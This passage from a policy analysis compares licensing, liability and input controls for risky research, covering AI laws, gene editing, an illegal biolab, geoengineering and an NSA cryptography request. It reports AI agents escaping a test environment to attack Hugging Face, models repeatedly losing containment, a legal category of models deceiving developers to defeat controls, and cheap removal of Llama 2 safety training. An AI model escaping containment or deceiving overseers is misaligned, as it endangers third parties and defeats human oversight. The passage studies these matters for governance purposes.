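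The 14-day limit is easy to check, but new techniques can produce research material that falls outside the definition it depends on. By 2023 scientists were making structures from stem cells that resembled early embryos closely enough to be useful for research, and the Act did not clearly cover them. British researchers responded in 2024 with a voluntary code. An AI law based on a fixed amount of computing power could become outdated in the same way, as developers learn to build more capable systems with less computing.

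The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 uses all three kinds of trigger. A private company needs one licence to hold significant amounts of plutonium or enriched uranium (materials) and another to build or run a reactor (an activity). For research reactors, Congress told the regulator to impose only the minimum regulation needed to protect security and public health, so that many kinds of research could continue. The Act also controls information, treating data on designing nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person works alone, has no security clearance and has never seen a government document.

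### What AI laws require before and during training

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from using its models internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that internal risk, normally every three months. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies ways to check their claims.

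No official has to approve the framework or the training run. A company can largely comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk. The hypothetical laboratory that raised $12 billion and sold nothing would have to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't have to write a framework or send the summaries.

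The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and the July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. It must also report a model that deceives it to defeat its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack.

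New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, where SB 53 usually allows 15 days. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and the amended law has no such ban. Even the original ban would have let a developer train the model.

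The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, though testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. Other EU laws still apply to the exempted work.

These exclusions are hard to reconcile with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed that threshold, which can happen before training ends. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the model's development. In guidelines published in 2025, the Commission interpreted this duty as lasting for the model's whole life, starting with the main training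 run.

The most natural reading that reconciles the two is that a company planning to sell a model in Europe has to manage the risks of training it, while a company that keeps the model to itself mostly does not. Internal use can still count if it is essential to a product or affects people's rights. The prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so it probably fell under the research exclusion. A court would have to stretch the language to call the escape a real-world test, even though it happened in the real world. If GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was on the European market, the Commission would have firmer grounds to ask about that model.

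The enforcement powers that the Commission gained in August 2026 include fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can also restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. These powers are considerable, but they apply to a market, so they can't deprive a developer of customers for a model it has not released. The Act also does not give the Commission an express power to halt a training run. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Martino Lena points out that the Code names the stages at which developers must disclose something but lets them define what is relevant.

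| Law | What triggers it | Permission before work starts? |
|---|---|---|
| US select agent rules | Holding a listed pathogen or toxin | Yes, to hold it; a few experiments need separate approval |
| UK contained-use rules | Genetically modifying a microorganism | Yes, for the two higher-risk classes |
| UK embryo law | Creating, keeping or using a human embryo | Yes, for every project |
| US Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear material, a reactor or weapons data | Yes, for the material and the reactor |
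| California's SB 53 | Training a model above 10²⁶ operations | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | No |
| EU AI Act | Putting a general-purpose model on the market | No, though large models need early notification |

The US has no federal equivalent. A 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, including planned ones, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend development is still only proposed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* lists a stricter plan from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want to permanently ban companies from developing "superintelligence". Under their plan, a developer could not earn permission by proving safety.

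### Is an experiment a form of speech?

Any American law requiring permission to train a model would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Challengers would argue that software is speech because it is written in a language, and that research is protected because scientists need it to find out what to say. These arguments are much stronger against limits on publication than against limits on experiments.

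The government came closest to winning a case about publication in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data, and a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, blocked its publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it could help another country build the bomb sooner. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

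No appeals court decided whether Warren was right, so the case is weak authority for censoring science. It does show how much the government had to argue to stop one article. American courts presume that officials may not prevent publication, and the government must justify any restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and go to court quickly. A law that made scientists prove a paper harmless before publishing it would reverse that burden and would probably fail.

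The Supreme Court has never held that the First Amendment protects a laboratory experiment as such, and nobody in the *Progressive* case claimed a right to build a hydrogen bomb. Courts generally allow rules on conduct that burden speech only incidentally, if the rules serve an important purpose and go no further than necessary. For example, a biologist who keeps an unregistered culture of plague is breaking the law even if she learns something from it.

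Computer code is harder to classify, because the same text can explain an idea and carry it out. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley in the early 1990s, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he would need an arms export licence, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), two of three judges on a federal appeals court held that source code was speech in his case. They also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no proper court review. The full court withdrew that opinion to hear the case again. The government then relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a final ruling on these questions.

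Later courts have mostly treated code as speech but allowed the government to regulate it for what it does when it runs. On that view, a law could require a licence for a training run because the resulting system might escape or help someone build a weapon. A developer would reply that training a language model means computing on text to produce a system that writes text, and that the Supreme Court has described creating information as speech. That argument would be strong if officials could refuse a licence because of a model's opinions, but much weaker if the criteria were containment, security and the ability to cause physical harm.

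Releasing an open-weight model is closer to publication than training one is, so a ban on release might be harder to defend than a licence requirement for training. A law about research would therefore be safer from legal challenge if Congress dealt with training and release separately. The law should also give the regulator written criteria and a deadline, and let the developer appeal to a court. The Constitution might not require all of these safeguards for a rule about conduct, but their absence troubled the judges in Bernstein's case.

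A transparency law could be more open to legal challenge than a licensing requirement. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force the social media company X to report on how it moderates hate speech and other contested content, because the state would be compelling it to speak. A developer challenging SB 53 would start from that case, but the law may well survive, because facts about a model's containment are much less controversial than opinions about hate speech.

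### A request from the NSA

In the second half of 2026, the US government asked private companies to stop research that it considered dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and code-making agency, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

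Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the agency asked the two companies to do AI cryptography research only through tightly defined teams working closely with it. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there had been a discovery and called it "new" and "valid", but said there was no immediate danger.

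It is unclear how far the companies complied. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They did not mention a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) says the statement appeared to confirm that the tests were continuing. VandeHei reports that some of the companies may not have paused.

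The companies had become more secretive since the summer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack threatened a system in use. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI would not even say exactly when they had made their discoveries.

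The NSA had little choice but to ask, because no statute gives it a general power to order a private company to stop mathematical research. The government can keep a patent application secret, and it can restrict the export of technical information, as it did to Anthropic with an export-control order in 2026. Neither power is designed to stop a company from studying a problem in its own California offices.

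The request had advantages: it was quick, it did not require a public hearing that would have shown other countries where to look, and the companies had already brought their findings to the government. VandeHei calls the episode "smart, proactive thinking", and it may have been, as a response to an emergency. He also thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the leading models for such dangers, which makes it a plausible verifier.

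But a request has no standard of proof, so the NSA did not have to show that the research was too dangerous, nor did the companies have to show that it was safe enough. A company that paused lost time, while a competitor could legally carry on. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that disagrees with such a decision has no obvious way to appeal, and the public can't tell whether officials are too strict or too lenient. A company may also find it hard to refuse a request from a government that buys its products and controls its exports.

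### Reviewing cryptography papers in the 1980s

The NSA had tried a similar approach before, more openly. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish serious work on codes, a field that had been largely a government monopoly. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that its conferences might be breaking arms export law. The following year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew the order after an outcry.

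The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981, a study group organised by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes and would have to explain them as far as secrecy allowed. If the two sides disagreed, a five-member committee would advise them, but the author could still publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought the NSA had not shown that open research did any harm.

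Under this scheme, the burden of persuasion stayed with the NSA. Many researchers sent in papers, and the agency objected to few of them, so the arrangement was easy to accept. In 1989 the agency objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, who designed ciphers at Xerox. Xerox agreed not to publish it, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who had not agreed to withhold it and posted it on the internet.

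The 1981 scheme covered only publication, while the 2026 request asked companies to limit the research itself. The request may also be easier to make effective, because only a few companies have models this capable and they can protect their results with their own security. Papers are harder to contain because reviewers and colleagues can copy them. Once several more developers have such models, the NSA will have to persuade each of them, including any that don't want a relationship with the government.

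### Liability instead of permission

A state can also let research go ahead and sue afterward over any damage. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Maryland's attorney general had declined to sue Facebook over its experiment on users. Bonta had more to lose, because *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

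The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* directly targets research. It alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its models while training and experimenting with them, tested them in an environment with known flaws, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

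Bonta relies on two laws that apply to businesses of every kind. The first forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says OpenAI misled people about how carefully it ran its tests. The second covers public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a whole community. California courts have extended nuisance law beyond the cases people usually associate with it, such as polluted rivers. They held former makers of lead paint responsible for promoting it for use in homes, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. Courts elsewhere have been less willing to extend it, and in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to the marketing of opioid painkillers.

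OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That is a fair point about policy but a weak legal defence, since breaking a law isn't excused by others breaking it too. The company may have a better argument that it couldn't have foreseen the hack. According to KQED, OpenAI told its models to hack but not to break into another company's servers. The state will answer that a company testing how well a model breaks into computers should expect it to try to get out of the test environment.

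The state carries the burden of proof on both claims, probably to the ordinary civil standard, but a lawsuit gives it better tools for getting evidence. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the company to produce its records and let the state question its engineers under oath. No outside verifier of frontier AI has had a legal right to that much access.

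The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, too little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. But a court might instead count a violation each time a member of the public received a misleading statement. In 2020 a California judge counted about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of surgical mesh and fined it $344 million, which an appeal court cut to $302 million. A developer deciding whether to delay a test in 2027 can't know how large a penalty to plan for.

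Suing over broken promises could also make companies promise less. Part of the case against OpenAI is that it fell short of its own policies and public assurances, so a company that had said nothing about containment would be harder to accuse of deception. SB 53 limits large developers' ability to stay silent by requiring them to publish a framework. The nuisance claim does not depend on promises, so it would be the more useful precedent for research safety if it succeeds.

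Four days before the state sued, advocacy groups including Public Citizen sought to prevent another disaster by asking a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They can point to real attacks, so they have much more evidence than the people who tried to stop the particle colliders. But private plaintiffs in California, unlike the attorney general, generally have to show that an unfair business practice cost them money or property, or that a public nuisance harmed them in some special way.

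The state's request for an injunction may matter more than the money. If Bonta wins, the judge could order OpenAI to fix its test environment, or even to show the court that new safeguards work before it runs another test of this kind. The second order would put the burden of proof on OpenAI before an experiment, without a new statute. Neither order would bind OpenAI's competitors, who could keep testing until someone sued them too.

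## Can research escape the rules by being done elsewhere?

A California judge could order OpenAI to prove its safeguards before it runs another hacking test, but that order would not bind a laboratory in Shenzhen. Researchers can get around a rule by working in another country, using a private site that no regulator knows about, or doing something too small or cheap for the rule to cover. People have done all three outside AI. In some cases no rule existed, and in others officials failed to detect the work or the penalty failed to deter it.

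### He Jiankui and the forged ethics review

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist and entrepreneur at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He hoped the edit would make them resistant to HIV, which their father had.

In 2003, a team that included John Zhang, a fertility doctor who worked in New York, reported a pregnancy in China from a technique in which doctors move the nucleus of one fertilised egg into another. None of the fetuses survived. The health ministry quickly banned the technique, and its 2003 guidelines also prohibited gene editing in fertility treatment, according to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*. But ministerial guidelines are harder to enforce than a statute.

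He also needed approval from an ethics committee. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) recounts that official investigators concluded his team had forged this approval and used it to recruit eight couples. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team had other people take the men's blood tests. A genuine committee might have stopped the project because the editing added risk for very little benefit. Doctors can already keep a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm before fertilisation, and He's team did that too.

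Many scientists, including some abroad, knew what He Jiankui was planning, but none spoke out publicly. The story came out because his team had listed the trial in a public Chinese registry, where a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found it. He Jiankui then announced the births on YouTube. The *People's Daily* website published an article celebrating the work as a historic breakthrough, then deleted it after condemnation spread.

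In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine without a licence. A qualified doctor doing the same experiment might have escaped that charge. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* compares his sentence with maximum terms of 10 years in Britain and 20 in France for similar conduct. China has since closed this gap by amending its criminal law. The amendment, in force since 1 March 2021 according to *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*, makes implanting an edited embryo a crime in itself, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

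China therefore had a rule, but it failed to detect or deter the violation. The forged approval is the more worrying failure for anyone who wants researchers to prove safety first, because requiring proof does nothing if no authority checks that the approval is real.

### What the federal government could not do in Reedley

Outsiders had seen the company's pathogens before Jesalyn Harper, a city code inspector, found its unlicensed laboratory in Reedley in December 2022. In mid-2022, a customer who had sued over faulty COVID tests obtained a court-ordered inspection of the company's earlier site in Fresno. The inspection showed pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*. The company then moved to Reedley and changed its name.

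Harper told the county and the FBI what she had found. Local officials told congressional investigators that the FBI closed its inquiry about two months later, believing there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property. They also said the CDC would not take their calls until their congressman intervened, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*. Newsweek reported that the CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism.

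Federal officials had few powers over the laboratory. No federal law required it to register for pathogens that are not select agents, including HIV and tuberculosis. Buyers did not have to show photo ID, which Americans need to buy some cold medicines. The laboratory's operator, Jia Bei Zhu, was a fugitive from Canada, and his company had bought pathogens from reputable American suppliers. Importing infectious material does require a CDC permit, but the committee found that the agency had no way to detect importers who didn't apply for one. The city and county had to handle the clean-up. It cost $350,000, and the city had to rely on a decades-old ordinance to take action against the property, according to the Office of Rep. Costa.

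In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu of fraud, distributing misbranded tests and lying to the FDA. None of the 12 counts was for keeping pathogens. His lawyers have asked for a new trial, and KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) gives 14 December as the new sentencing date.

The danger posed by the laboratory is still disputed. The Justice Department says that federal agencies traced the pathogens to a failed attempt to make COVID tests and found no risk to people. The committee concluded in 2023 that nobody could know the risk without testing the vials. The department could draw on a trial, and its explanation of what Zhu was doing is convincing. Its assurance about the risk is less convincing, because trial testimony can't identify what was in an untested vial.

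Officials then missed a second site. According to briefing slides from the Nevada Office of Emergency Management, items from California went to unlicensed premises in Las Vegas and, in late 2023, to a house there. Zhu was in federal custody from that October. *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026) reports that investigators searched the house only in early 2026, after several visitors reported becoming "deathly ill". The FBI said many of the materials had degraded too far to identify.

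So no federal rule covered most of what was in the building, and enforcing the local rules depended on someone walking past. The case is weak evidence about serious scientists, because Zhu's business was selling fake tests and he staffed it with former phone salespeople and supermarket workers. But Howell estimates that the private sector does about a quarter of American pathogen research, and the same gap in federal rules applies to any of that work that doesn't use select agents. A bill written in response to Reedley would make distributors keep records of every transfer and would require a study of a national database of high-containment laboratories, according to Capitol Releases. In 2026 one of its supporters was still asking House leaders to advance it (Office of Rep. Kiley's *Rep. Kiley Urges House Leadership to Advance Bipartisan Bill*).

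### Balloons over Baja California

In April 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, released two weather balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico (Garrison, 2023, *How two weather balloons led Mexico to ban solar geoengineering*). Sulphur particles in the stratosphere reflect sunlight, and some scientists think releasing enough of them could cool the planet. Iseman's company, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" to people who want to offset their emissions.

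Iseman told no government beforehand, and no Mexican law required him to. The launches became known because he publicised them. Gizmodo reported that he later changed his account from two balloons to one, and that the company then promised to tell agencies about its activities in Mexico, "if any". The Mexican government was therefore responding to an event that might not have happened as he described it.

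In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would prohibit geoengineering experiments. The company Make Sunsets stopped work there, and by 21 February it had reported three launches near Reno, Nevada. Mexico had set no date for its ban to begin, according to Climate Home News' *Mexico launches global push for geoengineering restrictions*. It is doubtful that the ban ever became law. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called the company "already banned in Mexico" in a 2025 press release, but on another page EPA describes only a Mexican plan for a ban and says it knows of no country that has explicitly banned deployment.

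Iseman's reason for choosing Mexico is also unclear. The company said it chose Mexico because a gram of sulphur cools more near the tropics, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *By prohibiting solar geoengineering experiments, Mexico sets a global example of precaution*. Frank Biermann, a political scientist who opposes the technology, suspected that the company feared legal trouble at home, but its quick move to Nevada is evidence against that.

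Federal law in the United States did little to stop Make Sunsets. A 1971 statute requires people who modify the weather to report it but not to get permission. In April 2025, EPA demanded information from the company, which by its own account had made more than 124 releases. EPA admitted that it did not know where they took place. SRM360's *US Environmental Protection Agency Shines Spotlight on "Make Sunsets"* points out that it was unclear whether the Clean Air Act applied at all. The company had planned loads of 10 to 500 grams of sulphur for its early flights, while air pollution permits mostly concern sources that emit tons a year.

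Some states removed the size limit. In 2024, Tennessee banned releases intended to affect the weather or sunlight, and Florida followed in 2025 with penalties of up to five years in prison. Both laws were partly inspired by conspiracy theories about aircraft trails, but they apply even to a single balloon. Make Sunsets can still launch from a state without such a law, and police can enforce a ban only if they notice the balloon.

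Mexico had no such rule at first. When it promised one, the company moved its work to another country. The physical harm was negligible, since commercial flights put sulphur in the stratosphere every day, as the climate scientist David Keith told Reuters.

### What makes research controllable

He Jiankui could not have worked alone. He needed a fertility clinic, volunteers and two embryologists, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, whom *Human genome editing* names as the colleagues convicted with him. Handling embryos also takes skill that people learn by practice and can't get from a manual. The authorities therefore had plenty of people to question afterwards, and they could have learned of the work beforehand if any of those people had gone to an official.

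He Jiankui also wanted recognition, which is hard to get for secret work. No journal has published his paper on the twins, and *The CRISPR Journal* retracted an article of his on ethics. Iseman needed publicity to sell credits. Zhu did not want fame or informed customers, and his laboratory was the hardest to find.

Those differences suggest five conditions that make a rule on research easier to enforce. The last two columns apply them to AI.

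| Condition | Embryo editing | Reedley | Balloons | Training a frontier model | Modifying an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people can do it | Mostly | No | No | Yes | No |
| It costs a lot | Moderately | No | No | Yes | No |
| Its inputs are visible | Clinics and patients | Purchases that nobody checked | Barely | Data centres and power | Barely |
| It needs tacit skill | Yes | Little | No | Yes | Some, and less each year |
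| Customers or journals refuse the results | Journals do | Customers did not know | Some buyers might | Only if a law or contract makes them | No |

Frontier training meets the first four conditions better than embryo editing does, because only a handful of companies can afford it and they need huge buildings and hundreds of specialists. It does worse on the fifth, because a developer can benefit without publishing or selling anything, by using the model itself to write code or design the next one. A law could partly restore this condition by barring banks, government departments and other large customers from buying an unlicensed developer's services.

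### Open-weight models limit what a licence can do

Experiments on trained models are much harder to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run tests or further training on a rented machine. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported that they had undone the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Models have changed greatly since, but modifying an existing model is still far cheaper than building one.

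The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a law requires a safety case for hacking experiments on any model above a certain level of ability, and an open-weight model reaches that level eight months later. From then on, a student can run the same experiment at home. The law still binds companies and universities, which have managers and lawyers, but it can no longer prevent the experiment.

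A threshold based on computing power wouldn't catch the student either. The European Commission's guidelines, for example, generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A threshold low enough to catch the student would also cover thousands of harmless projects, and no regulator has enough reviewers to check them all.

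A delay of eight months can still be useful. After Anthropic built Mythos, it gave selected organisations access first so that they could repair their software before others had anything similar. A licence that delays wider access to dangerous abilities can also give people time to prepare, provided they use it.

Officials also have one point of control left, the decision to publish a model's weights. Every strong open-weight model began with an expensive training run by an identifiable company. Requiring that company to prove safety before release would cover what outsiders might do with the model, which no rule applied after release can do well. But the requirement would have to apply in every country with a capable developer, because weights published in one country are available in all the others.

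### Do strict rules drive research abroad?

Opponents of licensing argue that a strict national rule moves dangerous work to places with weaker rules, where the country has less influence over it. The best evidence for this comes from reproductive medicine. In 2016 John Zhang's New York clinic helped a Jordanian couple have a baby from an egg containing DNA from a second woman. His team transferred the embryo in Mexico, where, he told a reporter, there were no rules.

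Gene-editing research may also move abroad. The start-up Preventive has raised about $30 million to study editing embryos to prevent hereditary disease, and is considering the United Arab Emirates as a location, according to Business Standard (2025). The company says it will not begin human trials until it has established safety. No federal statute bans editing an embryo in an American laboratory, as the Stanford law professor Henry Greely explains in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. But starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo requires FDA permission, and Congress has barred the agency from considering such requests. A reporter told KQED that embryo editing is legal in the Emirates.

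But researchers have few places to go for the final step, starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) cites a 2020 survey of 96 countries that found none that allowed this and 70 with policies against it. The paper also mentions Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist who openly wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness. He did not get official approval, and he has not gone ahead. Countries without a rule also tend to write one after somebody exploits the gap, as China did in 2003 and Mexico tried to do twenty years later, though this only protects them from researchers who come afterward.

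Researchers sometimes move to a country with strict rules because it offers other advantages. In 2001 the stem-cell biologist Roger Pedersen left California for Cambridge in England, where every embryo project needs a licence. Britain offered public money and settled rules, while the US government was debating whether to fund the work at all. Similarly, the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found in a 2017 review that environmental rules had some effect on where companies invest, mostly in heavily polluting industries, but that the effect was small compared with transport costs, closeness to customers and other factors.

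A frontier AI developer would find it harder to move abroad than a fertility clinic would. It would have to move or replace its data centres and staff, and the US government could restrict the export of its chips and models. A government can also apply a law to its citizens abroad. Until 2008, German scientists risked prosecution at home for joining stem-cell projects abroad that German law prohibited. The law also discouraged legitimate collaboration, and parliament then limited the penalties to work inside Germany.

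The stronger version of the objection is that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones may do the work first, without anyone having to move. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they would not stop a dangerous training run. To keep the country ahead of China, President Trump asked American companies in 2026 not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

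### What a country gains by acting alone

Supporters reply that a rule covering only the largest developers still reduces the danger. For accidents during research, simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose ten developers worldwide each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a disastrous accident, for a total risk of about 1 in 100. If a law covers eight of them and cuts their risk by 90 per cent, the total falls to about 1 in 360. The law would make things worse only if the risk from the other two rose to more than four and a half times its original level. That could happen if they took over most of the work or became much more careless in a race to catch up, but a modest shift of research abroad would not be enough.

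A proof requirement helps less when the danger comes from a new ability existing at all, because a country acting alone can't gain more time than its lead. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of everyone else. If the requirement delays them by six months, the world gets six more months to prepare. If it delays them by a year, a foreign company outside the rule builds the first such system, eight months after the American companies would have.

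The lead may not be fixed, however, because companies that are behind learn from the leaders' products and papers and may slow down too when there is less to copy. Nobody has measured how much they would slow down, so a long unilateral delay is risky and much harder to defend than a short one.

### Where international agreement stands

A longer delay would need at least the United States and China to agree. Their first official talks on AI risk, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic question and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said Beijing tends to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of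 the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration had little interest in continuing until Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue by late September, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. At a summit in Washington that week, the two presidents set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* puts the next round in November. China's account of the talks also mentions working together to prevent misuse, according to *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026).

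Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, reporting on the talks, found no written statement containing that promise.

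Wider international efforts have not gone further. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, largely excludes research on systems that are not yet in use. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, promising outside testing "where appropriate". The United States and China did not sign, according to The Next Web. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

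None of these texts requires a developer to prove anything before an experiment, or lets one country check another's training runs. The incident channel could be useful sooner. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese firm the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, officials could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident, assuming the company had noticed it by then.

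## Could control of chips, cloud computing and DNA orders close the gap?

No treaty lets officials discover a training run they haven't heard of, but every such run uses chips that somebody sold or rented out. A government that can't watch every researcher can sometimes watch the few companies that supply them. The United States already does this with cold medicines that contain an ingredient of methamphetamine. Pharmacies check each buyer's ID and limit how much each person can buy, so the police depend less on finding every illegal laboratory. A rule on suppliers applies to all their customers, whoever funds the research and whether or not the researcher belongs to an institution.

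Controlling an input works best when the input is scarce, few companies sell it and it has no substitute. For frontier AI, the input is advanced chips, which developers buy or rent from cloud providers. For much of biology, it is DNA made to order.

### From a chip order to a safety case

Suppose a law requires a safety case for any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the run would occupy about 32,000 of them for three months. A cloud provider would know from the size of the order that the customer might cross the threshold. It would check the customer's identity, tell the regulator about the booking and refuse to start the run until the customer produced an approval. A developer with its own data centre has no cloud provider to report it, so officials would have to rely on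 the chip maker's sales records and on technical checks of where the chips were and what they were running.

No country has the whole chain. At the beginning of December 2026, its links stood as follows:

| Link | Status | Does it reach a privately funded US laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | In force in the EU and California; proposed in Congress | Yes, on the developer's own figures |
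| Identity checks by cloud providers | In force for some overseas data centres | No |
| Early notice of large runs | In force in the EU for models headed for its market; a 2024 US proposal never took effect | Only if it plans to sell in Europe |
| Chip location checks | Prototypes, and a US bill close to a vote | No, the bill concerns exports |
| Workload checks | Research and partial prototypes | No |

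The existing thresholds depend on developers calculating their own figures honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the jurisdictions it compared had an independent technical way to check a reported figure or detect an unreported run. Cloud providers' billing records could provide this check, at least for rented chips.

The US government has twice tried to make cloud companies identify their customers, both times targeting foreigners. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could help hackers, according to Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*. More than a year later, the rule was still a proposal.

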